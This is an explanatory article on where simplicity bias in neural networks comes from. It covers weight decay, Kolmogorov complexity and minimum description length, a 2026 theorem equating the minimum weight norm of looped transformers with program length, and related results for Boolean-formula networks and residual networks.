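# Simplicity bias in neural networks: does weight regularisation at finite precision favour short programs?

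## Program length, weight norm and numerical precision

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a trained neural network to compute a simple function when many functions, simple and complicated, would fit its training data equally well. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. The basic method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples. This procedure does not explicitly favour simple functions, yet the resulting networks often generalise, meaning that they also do well on examples outside the training set. Researchers disagree about where a simplicity bias could come from and what "simple" should mean. One recent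 proposal links the bias to two ordinary features of training, a penalty on large weights and the limited number of digits in which a computer stores each weight.

### Networks that could memorise

The puzzle took its modern form from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Because the new labels were unrelated to the images, they expected training to fail or at least slow down badly. With all settings unchanged, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and scored at chance on new images. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from runs without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images).

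| Network | True labels, test, no weight decay | True labels, test, weight decay | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75 | 86.03 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00 | 83.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 76.07 | 77.36 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.39 | 53.35 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.51 | 50.39 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

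Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by the capacity of the class of functions, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that, because networks can be trained to fit random labels, even the part of the class that training reaches must have high capacity. The classical theorems remain true, but their condition of low capacity is not met even if we count only the functions that training reaches.

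Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, but it doesn't remove any function from the set that the network can express. In the table, its effect ranges from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation of this sort is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation.

Later work found larger effects where data are scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. With standard settings, including a weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together, the loss fell steadily with model size. The best weight decay for the two largest models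 was 3.2, about thirty times the usual value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a formula for the loss with a separate term for overfitting. This term grows with the number of repeated passes and with the ratio of weights to distinct tokens. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the term's coefficient by about 70%.

### The length of the shortest program

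If the set of expressible functions cannot tell a network that generalises from one that has memorised noise, some property of the individual function might. Kolmogorov complexity is the most general candidate. Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, and write programs as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s is the length of the shortest program that makes U print s and halt:

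K(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s }

Here |p| is the number of bits in the program p, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f.

A program that prints a million alternating bits (010101...) needs only an instruction to repeat "01" and the number 500,000, which fits in 19 bits. The whole program might take 200 bits. A million coin tosses have 2^1,000,000 possible results, but there are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits. So fewer than one result in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits, and for nearly all the others the program more or less has to contain the string.

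K depends on the choice of machine, within limits. A program for another universal machine V also runs on U if an interpreter for V precedes it, so K on U and K on V differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as the invariance theorem. The constant can be large. For example, a machine could be built to print a particular sequence of a million coin tosses in response to a one-bit instruction, and the sequence would count as simple on that machine. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that because a change of encoding can make a short hypothesis long, there is no encoding-independent fact about which single hypothesis is simple. The invariance theorem resolves this problem only in the limit of very complex objects, and any given network and dataset are finite.

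K also cannot be computed. One can run all short programs in parallel, and the shortest one found so far that prints s gives an upper bound on K(s). But a shorter program that is still running might print s later, and no general method can decide whether it will halt.

Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing any data. His universal prior gives a string s the total weight of all the programs that print it. A program p of |p| bits has weight 2^(−|p|), the probability of producing it with |p| coin tosses. The shortest program dominates this sum, so the weight of s is 2^(−K(s)) up to a constant factor. The alternating string gets roughly 2^(−200), and a typical random string gets roughly 2^(−1,000,000).

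### Paying for the model and for the data

A short program is no use if it fits the data badly. The minimum description length (MDL) principle puts simplicity and fit in the same unit. Shaw and colleagues illustrate it with two people, Alice and Bob, who both hold the inputs X, while only Alice holds the labels Y. She sends Bob a model h, then the labels in a code that exploits the model's predictions. The total length of this two-part code is

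−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h)

where α is a prior over models that the two agreed on beforehand, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct labels. MDL selects the model with the smallest total.

For 50,000 images in ten classes, sending the labels without a model takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, per image, which is about 166,000 bits in total. If the labels are random, hardly any model can lower that total, by the counting argument above, so a network that has memorised them must take about 166,000 bits to describe. A network that fits the true labels can have a much shorter description. Description length can therefore distinguish the network trained on random labels from the one trained on true labels.

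Whether it does so in practice depends on the code for the weights. The Inception network in the table has 1,649,402 weights. At 32 bits each they take about 53 million bits, more than three hundred times as many as the bare labels, so under this code the network is a very poor description even of true labels. Shaw and colleagues attribute this apparent conflict with MDL to the uniform code, since other methods often compress trained networks substantially. A better code has to give some settings of the weights shorter codewords than others.

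### Weight norms and weight decay

A weight norm measures the total size of the weights. For weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the p-th power of the p-norm is the sum of the absolute values raised to the power p:

‖w‖ₚᵖ = Σ |wᵢ|ᵖ

The non-zero count is the number of weights that are not zero. For the weights (2, −1, 0, 0), the 1-norm is 3, the squared 2-norm is 5 and the non-zero count is 2.

With learning rate η, decay strength λ and loss L, one step of gradient descent with weight decay is

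w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η ∇L(w)

Plain gradient descent on the penalised loss L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖₂² takes exactly the same step as direct weight decay, because the gradient of the penalty is λw. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, state this equivalence for standard SGD and show why it fails for Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its past size. Adam divides the penalty's contribution as well, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under direct decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) makes the same point and extends it to SGD with momentum. Kim and colleagues obtained the language-model results above with AdamW, the variant of Adam that decays the weights directly, so their training was not exactly descent on a loss with a squared-norm penalty.

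Krogh and Hertz (1991) gave an early explanation of why weight decay helps in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. They proved that in a linear network it selects the smallest weight vector that solves the problem, which suppresses components irrelevant to the task. For example, if an input is always zero in the training data, the data don't constrain its weight. Decay shrinks that weight to zero, whereas without decay it would keep its random starting value and harm predictions once the input varies.

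A Bayesian derivation connects the penalty to description length. Suppose that, before seeing data, each weight follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independently of the rest. The prior density of w is then proportional to exp(−‖w‖₂²/2σ²). If L(w) is the average over N examples of the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the labels have probability exp(−N·L(w)). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, and the negative logarithm of the product is

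−ln p(w | data) = N·L(w) + ‖w‖₂²/(2σ²) + constant

Dividing by N recovers the penalised loss, with λ = 1/(Nσ²). The weights that minimise this loss are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable setting given the prior and the data.

Measured in bits, the same expression is the length of a two-part code, with one term for the labels and one for the weights. In *Keeping the Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp (1993) concluded that the description length of finely quantised weights with a fixed Gaussian prior is, apart from a constant, proportional to the sum of their squares. A weight two standard deviations from zero takes about 2.9 more bits to encode than a weight at zero. They called the approach crude, and it is, because the Gaussian is an assumption and nothing so far relates a sum of squares to the length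 of a program.

### The minimum, the mass and the outcome of training

The MAP estimate is the single weight setting that minimises an objective, whereas the prior mass of a function is the total prior probability of all the weight settings that compute it. Suppose one setting, with prior probability 0.01, computes function A, while a thousand settings, each with probability 0.0001, compute function B. If both functions fit the data equally well, the MAP estimate is the setting for A, although B has ten times the prior mass. For programs this difference is small, because the shortest program alone supplies the universal prior's weight up to a constant factor. A similar result for networks would need its own proof.

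A theorem about minimum-norm weights does not by itself predict how a trained network will behave, because training can produce networks with the same weight norm and training loss that generalise differently. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a standard image classifier with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, and lowered the rate to a common value near the end. The runs finished with the same training loss and weight norm, and hence the same penalised loss, but differed in test error. The best results came only from large initial rates. They suggest that decay stops the weights from growing, which makes the random noise in SGD persist for longer, and that this noise steers training towards functions less sensitive to changes in the weights. They offer this mechanism as a conjecture with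 experimental support, but the difference in test error was observed directly.

### Weights on a grid, and networks with loops

With real-valued weights, norm and program length are unrelated. For example, a million coin tosses can be written as the binary digits of a single weight between 0 and 1. This weight has a small norm, but the shortest program that outputs it is about a million bits long.

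Storing weights on a grid closes this loophole. At constant precision every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ between −M and M, with δ and M the same for all networks. If δ is 1/4 and M is 2, a weight has 17 possible values and holds at most 4.1 bits, so a million coin tosses need roughly 245,000 weights. Each weight that is not zero adds at least δᵖ to the p-th power of the norm, and a network can no longer hide unlimited information in a small number. (Most hardware uses floating-point formats, in which the step grows with the size of the number.)

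The other requirement is that the network can run any program. A network of fixed depth performs the same number of successive steps on every input, but a program may need ten steps for one input and a billion for another, so no fixed number of layers is enough for every case. A looped network applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own output until a designated output signals a halt. Looping alone is not enough at constant precision, because a state of fixed size has finitely many configurations and must eventually repeat one. If the memory can also grow without bound, for instance as a lengthening sequence of positions, the network can simulate a universal machine and so run any program.

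### Five views and three questions

These ingredients meet in Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, a paper that changed substantially between May and November 2026; the version about networks that print a single string puts the smallest weight norm within a logarithmic factor of K. It is one of five views on where simplicity bias comes from:

- At constant precision, the smallest weight norm of a looped network that computes a function measures the length of the shortest program for it, so weight decay favours short programs.
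- In networks without loops, a suitable weight norm measures the size of a circuit, a fixed arrangement of elementary operations, or the length of a formula.
- The parameter–function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes, sends random weights mostly to simple functions, before any penalty or training.
- A function is simple if its weights tolerate error, because a few digits are then enough to specify them.
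- Ordinary penalties and optimisers do not reliably deliver short descriptions, so the training objective has to penalise description length directly.

Researchers disagree about whether a theorem about a fixed grid applies to the arithmetic in which networks actually train. They also disagree about whether training finds the weights of smallest norm, samples functions according to their prior mass, or does something else. A third disagreement is whether a short description, once found, explains generalisation at all. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that it does, and say they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model, rather than of a class of models, to success on new data.

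## The view that the smallest weight norm measures program length

The claim that weight decay favours short programs rests on a theorem about the smallest network that can compute each function. Musat published a loose form of it in May 2026 and a much tighter one in November 2026, under the new title *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*.

The November theorem covers functions that turn one string of symbols into another and that some program computes for every input. For such a function f, the neural complexity N(f) is the smallest p-th power of the weight norm among all constant-precision looped networks that compute f. As K(f) grows without limit,

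N(f) / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Dividing by δᵖ puts the norm in units of the smallest possible non-zero weight. With ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, δ is 1 and the left side is simply the smallest possible non-zero count. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right side is about 50,000.

Since K / log₂ K rises with K, the limit implies that a function with a longer shortest program has a larger smallest norm, provided the two lengths differ enough. If one function's shortest program is twice as long as another's, its smallest norm is larger once both programs are long enough. For programs of 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 bits, the theorem doesn't guarantee which function has the larger smallest norm. The choice of universal machine doesn't affect the limit, because it changes K by at most a constant.

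### A transformer that loops

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, holds a vector of numbers for every position in a sequence. Each block of the network updates these vectors in two stages. First, attention moves information between positions. Then a small network with one hidden layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. An ordinary transformer is a fixed stack of blocks, each with its own weights, whereas Musat's looped transformer applies a single block repeatedly.

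The input is a string s between a start marker and an end marker. After every pass the network appends one blank position on the right, so the sequence has |s| + 2 + t positions after t passes. This growing context provides the unlimited memory that a universal machine needs.

The November version also requires the weight grid to have M at least 1 and 1/δ a whole number, so a weight of exactly 1 is always available. Only the weights lie on the grid, and all intermediate values are exact fractions. All networks share one alphabet, but the vector width, the hidden-layer size, and the number and size of the attention heads (attention operations that run side by side) are unrestricted. The smallest norm is therefore a minimum over networks of every size, whereas training normally keeps the architecture fixed.

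This model uses hard attention, in which each position scores all positions and reads only from the one with the highest score, or from the average if several tie. Language models normally use soft attention, which mixes all positions and gives more weight to those with higher scores. The score can include a learned bonus for positions within a fixed distance, which lets a position pick out its left or right neighbour.

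Only the first position produces output. After each pass, one weighted sum of that position's vector determines whether the network emits a symbol, a set of scores determines which symbol, and another weighted sum determines whether the network halts. The emitted symbols form the output string. If the network never halts, it has no output for that input. Musat proves the November theorem for this architecture and states that the theorem holds for any constant-precision looped network with an unbounded memory tape.

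### From a network to a program

One half of the proof shows that a small norm implies a short program. A single fixed program can simulate any looped transformer given its sizes and weights, so it remains to show that these can be written down briefly.

Let W be the number of non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the p-th power of the norm, so W is at most the p-th power of the norm divided by δᵖ. A lower bound on W therefore gives a lower bound on the norm.

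Most of the network's neurons may be unnecessary. The model has no separate bias terms, so a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero always holds zero and can be deleted without changing the output. At most W neurons have a non-zero incoming weight, so after pruning, each weight matrix has at most about W rows and W columns, however wide the original network was.

The description then goes through each matrix row by row. To show which entries belong to which row, it is enough to write a 1 for every non-zero entry and a 0 at the end of every row, which costs a few bits per weight. (Musat gets the same cost from a code based on the 2^(m−1) ways to write a whole number m as an ordered sum.) Each entry also needs its column number, which takes about log₂ W bits, and its value, which takes a constant number of bits because the grid is fixed. Altogether

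K(f) ≤ W log₂ W + O(W)

where O(W) is a term no larger than some constant times W.

In a ternary network with 50,000 non-zero weights, each column number takes about 15.6 bits, so the addresses take 780,000 bits in total. The signs add 50,000 bits, and the row markers add a similar or somewhat larger amount. Any function that such a network computes therefore has a program whose length is roughly the sum of these plus the length of the fixed simulator, even if the network also has billions of zero weights.

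The inequality also gives a minimum number of weights for a complicated function. If K(f) is large, W has to be at least about K(f) / log₂ K(f). At that value of W, log₂ W equals log₂ K(f) − log₂ log₂ K(f), and the second term is negligible beside the first when K(f) is huge. So W log₂ W is about K(f), as the inequality requires.

### Why positions carry the logarithm

The value of a non-zero ternary weight carries only one bit, its sign. The weight's position in a matrix can carry more bits, and the number grows with the size of the matrix. The logarithm in the theorem comes entirely from these positions.

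One example in the May version is a permutation of N items, written as an N × N matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. For N = 1,000, the matrix has 1,000 non-zero entries, all equal to 1, so their values carry no information. But there are 1,000! such matrices, about 2^8529, so a typical one takes about 8,529 bits to specify, or about 8.5 bits for the position of each non-zero entry.

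Musat then describes a network that prints the matrix row by row as a string of a million zeros and ones. It keeps two one-hot vectors, lists of N numbers in which a single entry is 1 and the rest are 0. One of them, r, marks the current row, and the other, c, marks the current column. Multiplying the matrix P by c marks the row that has its 1 in the current column. Hidden unit i then computes

ReLU( rᵢ + (Pc)ᵢ − 1 )

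where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The result is 1 only if row i is both the current row and the row with the 1. Adding up the hidden units gives the current entry of the matrix. The network emits it, moves the column pointer one step, and moves the row pointer whenever the column pointer has gone all the way round.

The pointers and hidden units need a fixed number of weights per row, so the network's number of non-zero weights is proportional to N. The shortest program for a typical string of this kind has about N log₂ N bits, because it must specify the permutation. Program length therefore exceeds the number of non-zero weights by a factor that grows like log₂ N, and no general bound can remove this factor.

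### From a program to a network

The other half of the November proof shows that a short program implies a small norm, using a network that stores an arbitrary program in the same way that the permutation network stores a permutation. Suppose f has a program of n bits. The network has to hold these bits in its weights, read them out, and run the program.

The positions of non-zero weights in a matrix can store bits. For example, there are 120 ways to choose which two cells of a 4 × 4 matrix are non-zero, but only 64 possible 6-bit programs. If we list the patterns in a fixed order, each program can have its own pattern, so two weights can store six bits. In general, a b × b matrix with k non-zero entries can store n bits when the number of ways to choose k cells out of b² is at least 2ⁿ. Each non-zero entry has the smallest allowed size, δ, so it adds only δᵖ to the p-th power of the norm.

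With a larger matrix, each position carries more bits and k can be smaller. But a larger matrix also needs longer pointers, and their cost is proportional to b. The November version settles the trade-off with

b = n / (log₂ n)²  and  k = n / log₂(b² / n)

both rounded up. This k is large enough because there are at least (b²/k)ᵏ patterns, which is at least (b²/n)ᵏ as long as k does not exceed n, and the formula makes that at least 2ⁿ. As n grows, b becomes negligible beside n / log₂ n. At the same time b² / n is still nearly as large as n on a logarithmic scale, so each stored entry carries close to log₂ n bits.

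The reading circuit again has one-hot row and column pointers. On each pass it outputs 1 if the current cell has a non-zero entry and 0 if not, then moves to the next cell. With δ = 1, the matrix and the circuit together have k + 11b + 10 non-zero weights.

A second part of the network simulates a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules that depend on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. In the November construction, each position in the transformer's sequence represents one cell of the tape. The vector at that position records the cell's symbol and, if the tape head is there, the machine's state. Two attention heads copy the contents of the left and right neighbours. A third copies the contents of the cell under the tape head to every position,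 including the first, where the network produces its output. Hidden units in the MLP detect each combination of state and symbol and carry out the matching rule. The simulation needs at most 20 non-zero weights per combination, plus some for copying and clearing values. On each pass the tape head moves at most one cell and the tape grows by one cell, so the head never moves past the end of the tape.

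While the reader scans the matrix, the simulated machine stays idle at the start of the tape. On each pass the network writes the next bit into the blank position at the right end. The first few symbols give the program's length, which the machine needs to decode the rest. After the last bit is written, a switch starts the machine. The tape now holds the input, a separator and the encoded program. The machine recovers the program from the pattern of non-zero entries and runs it on the input. The machine's rules do not depend on the program, so it needs the same weights for every program.

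Before Musat's paper, there was separate evidence that looped transformers can run programs. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Lee, Papailiopoulos and four colleagues, 2023) showed how a transformer with a constant number of layers can emulate a small computer when it runs in a loop. In that construction, the program is part of the input and the weights stay fixed. The November proof needs the program to be stored in the weights, using about one non-zero weight per log₂ n bits, and the matrix and its reader meet that requirement.

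If π is the shortest program for f, then n = K(f), and the construction needs k non-zero weights plus terms that become negligible as n grows. The total is therefore about K / log₂ K, the same leading term as in the counting argument. Together, the two bounds imply that the ratio in the theorem tends to 1.

Neither the weight norm nor K depends on running time. For a program of a million bits, the matrix has about 6.3 million cells, and the network needs one pass for each cell before the simulated machine starts to decode. A program with a small K can also be extremely slow. In an appendix to the May version, Musat sketched a variant for networks with a limited number of passes and related it to Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

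### A program of a million bits

The ratio of the construction's non-zero weights to the leading term n / log₂ n approaches 1 as n grows, but it is still about eight for ternary weights and a program of n = 10⁶ bits. Here log₂ n is 19.93 and its square is 397.3, so b is 2,518 and the matrix has 6,340,324 cells, or 6.34 per program bit. Dividing n by log₂ 6.34, which is 2.665, gives k = 375,297. With the pointers, the total is 375,297 + 27,698 + 10, or about 403,000 non-zero weights, while n / log₂ n is about 50,170.

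The table repeats this arithmetic for longer programs. It leaves out the simulated machine, whose cost is the same in every row.

| Program length n (bits) | Matrix side b | Stored entries k | Total, k + 11b + 10 | Leading term, n / log₂ n | Total ÷ leading term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2,518 | 375,297 | 403,000 | 50,170 | 8.0 |
| 10⁹ | 1.12 million | 97.2 million | 109.5 million | 33.4 million | 3.3 |
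| 10¹² | 629 million | 53.8 billion | 60.7 billion | 25.1 billion | 2.4 |

By the same formulas, the total comes within 10% of the leading term only for programs of around 2^500 bits, far more than any physical computer could store. The recipe does not work for programs of 2^16 bits (8 kilobytes) or fewer, because the matrix would have no more cells than the program has bits.

Part of this excess arises because the November version uses a larger k than the proof needs. With the same matrix of side 2,518, about 145,500 entries are enough to give more than 2^1,000,000 patterns, which lowers the total to about 173,000. If we also choose b freely, the best total is about 161,000, at a matrix side of roughly 4,100. This is still 3.2 times the leading term. A better reading circuit might reduce the total further, but the theorem concerns only the limit, so it does not depend on these numbers.

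They do affect what we can conclude from the theorem about functions of ordinary size. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the counting argument gives a lower bound of at most about 62,700 non-zero ternary weights, the value of W at which W log₂ W reaches a million. The construction uses at least 161,000. The true minimum may be anywhere between these two numbers. It could also be somewhat outside them, because they leave out the counting argument's O(W) term and the weights the construction needs to simulate the machine. These bounds could show that a second function has a larger minimum norm than the first only if its shortest program were at least 2.8 million bits long.

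The proof gives no useful comparison for functions with programs of a few hundred bits, because the simulated machine, with up to 20 weights for every combination of state and symbol, would take up most of the weights in the construction. Some other network may well compute such a function with far fewer weights, but the theorem does not establish how that number depends on program length. Musat acknowledged the general problem in the May version, where the constants were also unspecified, and called the result conceptual rather than predictive at small scales.

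### From the May version to the November version

The May theorem concerned a network that starts from an all-zero state and prints a single string s. With N(s) for the smallest non-zero count of such a network, it consisted of two inequalities:

N(s) ≤ K(s) + c  and  K(s) ≤ c′ N(s) log₂ N(s) + c′

where c and c′ are constants that do not depend on s. Versions with the p-th power of the norm followed directly, since on a fixed grid this power and the non-zero count differ by at most constant factors.

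The first bound comes from a network that stores one program bit per weight, as a plus or minus sign. The second comes from a description of the network that lists each weight's layer, the neuron it comes from and the neuron it goes to. Each of these three entries takes about log₂ N bits, so the description has about 3N log₂ N bits. For a string with a million-bit program, the bounds allow N to be anywhere from about 23,000 to 1,000,000, even if we ignore the constants.

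With a gap this wide, weight decay need not favour shorter programs. The May bounds allow one string to have a million-bit program and need a million weights, while another has a ten-million-bit program and needs only 430,000 weights. A penalty on the norm would then favour the string with the longer program. The November theorem rules out such reversals between programs of very different length, if both are long enough.

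Two changes closed the gap. The new network stores the program in the positions of its weights instead of their signs, which lowers the number of weights needed from about K to about K / log₂ K. The new description lists entries row by row and needs only one long address per weight, so its leading term falls from 3N log₂ N to N log₂ N. The theorem now also covers functions with inputs, which is closer to what networks learn in practice. A constant function that prints s is a special case.

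The November version also fixes a weak point in the construction. In May, Musat used the universal network from earlier work by Qian Li and Yuyi Wang. A longer program needs a longer input sequence in that network, but Musat treated the space for the program as effectively unbounded. In the November proof, Musat builds a new simulator, and the growing context provides the space.

One remark in the May version conflicts with the November theorem. In that version, Musat argued that the saving from positions depends on the output format, because a network that had to print the permutation as a list of binary numbers, instead of a matrix of zeros and ones, would need about N log₂ N weights to convert the pointer positions into binary. The November theorem applies to every computable function, so it implies that a number of weights proportional to N is enough for such a list too. A looped network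 can produce the list without a large conversion table by running a small binary counter in step with the column pointer and reading off the number when it finds the 1.

Beyond the main theorem, the November version adds generalisation bounds and a result about a calibrated penalty. It also reverses a claim made in May about weight priors. Musat now thinks common priors over weights are unlikely to approximate the universal prior over functions.

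### How far the proof has been tested

The November version is a preprint by a single author at ETH Zurich, dated 19 November 2026. In it, Musat reports using AI assistance with the proofs. No peer review or independent check of the November proof appears to have been published. Such a check would be useful because the result changed a lot within six months, and the November theorem contradicts a remark in the May version.

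The proof describes a network by its non-zero entries, which is a standard counting argument that takes a few lines to verify. Several earlier papers support the general claim that looped transformers can run any program. An error is most likely in the circuitry that connects the reader to the simulator, where a bit that arrives one pass too early or too late would corrupt the program. This circuitry is finite and fully specified, so someone could test it by building it for a small matrix and running it.

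Neither version reports experiments. In May, Musat listed several predictions and presented them as untested. One was that weight decay should help more on tasks with short programs, such as algorithmic reasoning, than on tasks whose answers are close to random. Another was that networks whose number of passes grows with the difficulty of the input should do better than fixed-depth networks on targets with short programs.

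In the May version Musat proved that no program can compute neural complexity, the smallest non-zero count, for every string. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose smallest count exceeds, say, a billion. By the May bounds, the shortest program for this string would be about a billion bits or more, yet the search program would be far shorter. As with K, experiments can still find upper bounds, but they cannot in general show that no smaller network exists.

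## Circuit size and formula length in networks without loops

Most networks in use pass each input once through a fixed number of layers, so Musat's theorem about looped networks does not cover them. In one small class of these networks, the smallest weight norm is exactly the length of a logical formula. In deeper networks, a modified norm corresponds much more loosely to the size of a circuit.

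A Boolean function takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. A circuit computes it with AND, OR and NOT gates, which can use the results of earlier gates. The circuit's size is its number of gates. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of clauses. Each clause is an AND of literals, and a literal is an input or its negation. The formula's length is its number of literals.

### One neuron per clause

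Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, matched DNF formulas one to one with two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron computes

ReLU( Σ wⱼxⱼ + 1 − (number of weights equal to +1) )

The result is 1 if every input with weight +1 is 1 and every input with weight −1 is 0. Otherwise the sum is zero or negative and ReLU returns 0, so the neuron computes one clause. The output neuron computes an OR, returning 1 if at least one hidden neuron is active. A final switch can negate the answer.

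Take the majority function of three inputs, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1. It is true for 110, 101, 011 and 111, so a formula that lists these cases has four clauses of three literals, or 12 literals. But 110 and 111 differ only in the third input, so the clause "x₁ AND x₂" covers both. Two more clauses of this kind cover the rest, and the formula shrinks to six literals. The corresponding network has three hidden neurons:

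| Clause | Weights on x₁, x₂, x₃ | Bias | Output for 110 | Output for 111 | Output for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ AND x₃ | 1, 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ AND x₃ | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each literal is one non-zero weight, so the squared 2-norm of the first layer is 6 here and 12 for the longer formula. In general, the smallest first-layer norm among all such networks that compute f is the length of the shortest DNF formula for f. (The second layer adds one weight per clause, which this measure leaves out.)

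If a Boolean function of n inputs is true for t of the 2ⁿ input combinations, listing the combinations with the rarer output takes at most n · min(t, 2ⁿ − t) literals. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) used this count to bound formula size in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, needs the most literals the bound allows when written as such a list. Changing any single input changes the parity, so every clause must include all n inputs, and each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ odd combinations needs its own clause. For seven inputs, this gives 64 clauses and 448 literals.

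### Weight decay and short formulas

Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, which includes this work, describes training experiments on functions of seven inputs. The networks had 128 hidden neurons, twice as many as any such function needs. They were trained on 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested on the rest. Results were averaged over ten random splits.

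Ordinary gradient descent does not work on ternary weights, so the main experiments used Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The sampler proposes random changes to the weights and accepts each one with probability

min{ 1, exp(−κ ΔL − λ Δ‖θ‖²) }

where ΔL is the change in training loss and Δ‖θ‖² is the change in the number of non-zero weights. With κ = 1,000, the sampler almost never accepts a change that spoils the fit. The decay strength λ was 0 or 0.01.

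One set of targets was the parity of the first k inputs. The shortest formula for it has k · 2ᵏ⁻¹ literals, which is 1 for k = 1, 32 for k = 4 and 448 for k = 7. Without decay, the sampler eventually learned parities up to k = 4, but for k = 6 and k = 7 it never did better than chance. Decay improved test accuracy up to k = 4. For k = 1, accuracy was perfect with 64 training examples, and the weight norm fell far below its value without decay. For larger k, the sampler failed to learn even with decay. Mingard's explanation is that even the smallest network for these functions is large, and that random weights rarely produce them.

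The thesis also shows the first-layer weights during training on the k = 4 target. Test accuracy reached 89% without weight decay and 100% with it, and at 100% the weights encoded exactly the eight clauses of the shortest formula. For k up to 4, an exhaustive search for the shortest formula that fits the training data did only slightly better than the sampler with decay. So in this small setting, weight decay led training to the shortest formula.

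For k = 7, more training data made test accuracy worse. A likely reason is that an unseen input has seven neighbours that differ from it in one place, all with the opposite label. The more of these neighbours are in the training data, the more strongly a simple function will predict the wrong label.

The strength of the penalty is less clear. Mingard estimates that decay multiplies a function's probability by exp(−λK), where K is the length of its shortest formula. This assumes that the smallest network for each function outweighs all the larger ones that compute the same function. But at λ = 0.01 the acceptance rule makes an extra non-zero weight only about 1% less likely, and there are hundreds of places to put one. A penalty this weak should barely change the norm, so the runs may have used a different scale from the one the formula implies.

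These experiments cover tiny functions, and the sampling becomes intractable with many more inputs. The layout of one neuron per clause also follows from how the ternary network is built. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* that networks compute Boolean expressions with codes spread across many neurons. If ordinary networks do this, the length of a DNF formula may predict their weight norms poorly.

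### A norm weighted by sensitivity

For deeper networks with real-valued weights, the closest result is by Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*. It concerns residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to a running vector α:

α ← α + W · ReLU(Vα)

A binary circuit receives and returns binary digits, so it can only approximate a function of real numbers. Let C(f, ε) be the smallest number of gates needed to compute f with a root-mean-square error of at most ε. For many functions, C(f, ε) grows like ε^(−γ) as ε shrinks, for some rate γ. If γ is 3, cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many gates.

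On the network side, Jacot starts from a weighted norm:

R_lin(θ) = Σ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

The second factor measures how strongly the output responds to weight i, so a large weight with little influence on the output adds little to the norm.

This norm relates to circuit size by limiting how many weights the network needs. We call the i-th term of the sum aᵢ and replace each weight θᵢ by θᵢPᵢ/mᵢ, where Pᵢ is a random whole number with a Poisson distribution of mean mᵢ. The average weight stays the same, but when mᵢ is small the weight usually becomes zero. To first order, the expected squared error is Σ aᵢ²/mᵢ, and on average at most Σ mᵢ weights are nonzero. The best choice is mᵢ = aᵢ · R_lin/ε², which gives an error of ε with at most R_lin²/ε² nonzero weights on average. If R_lin is 10 and we allow an error of 0.1, about 10,000 weights are enough, even if the original network had billions.

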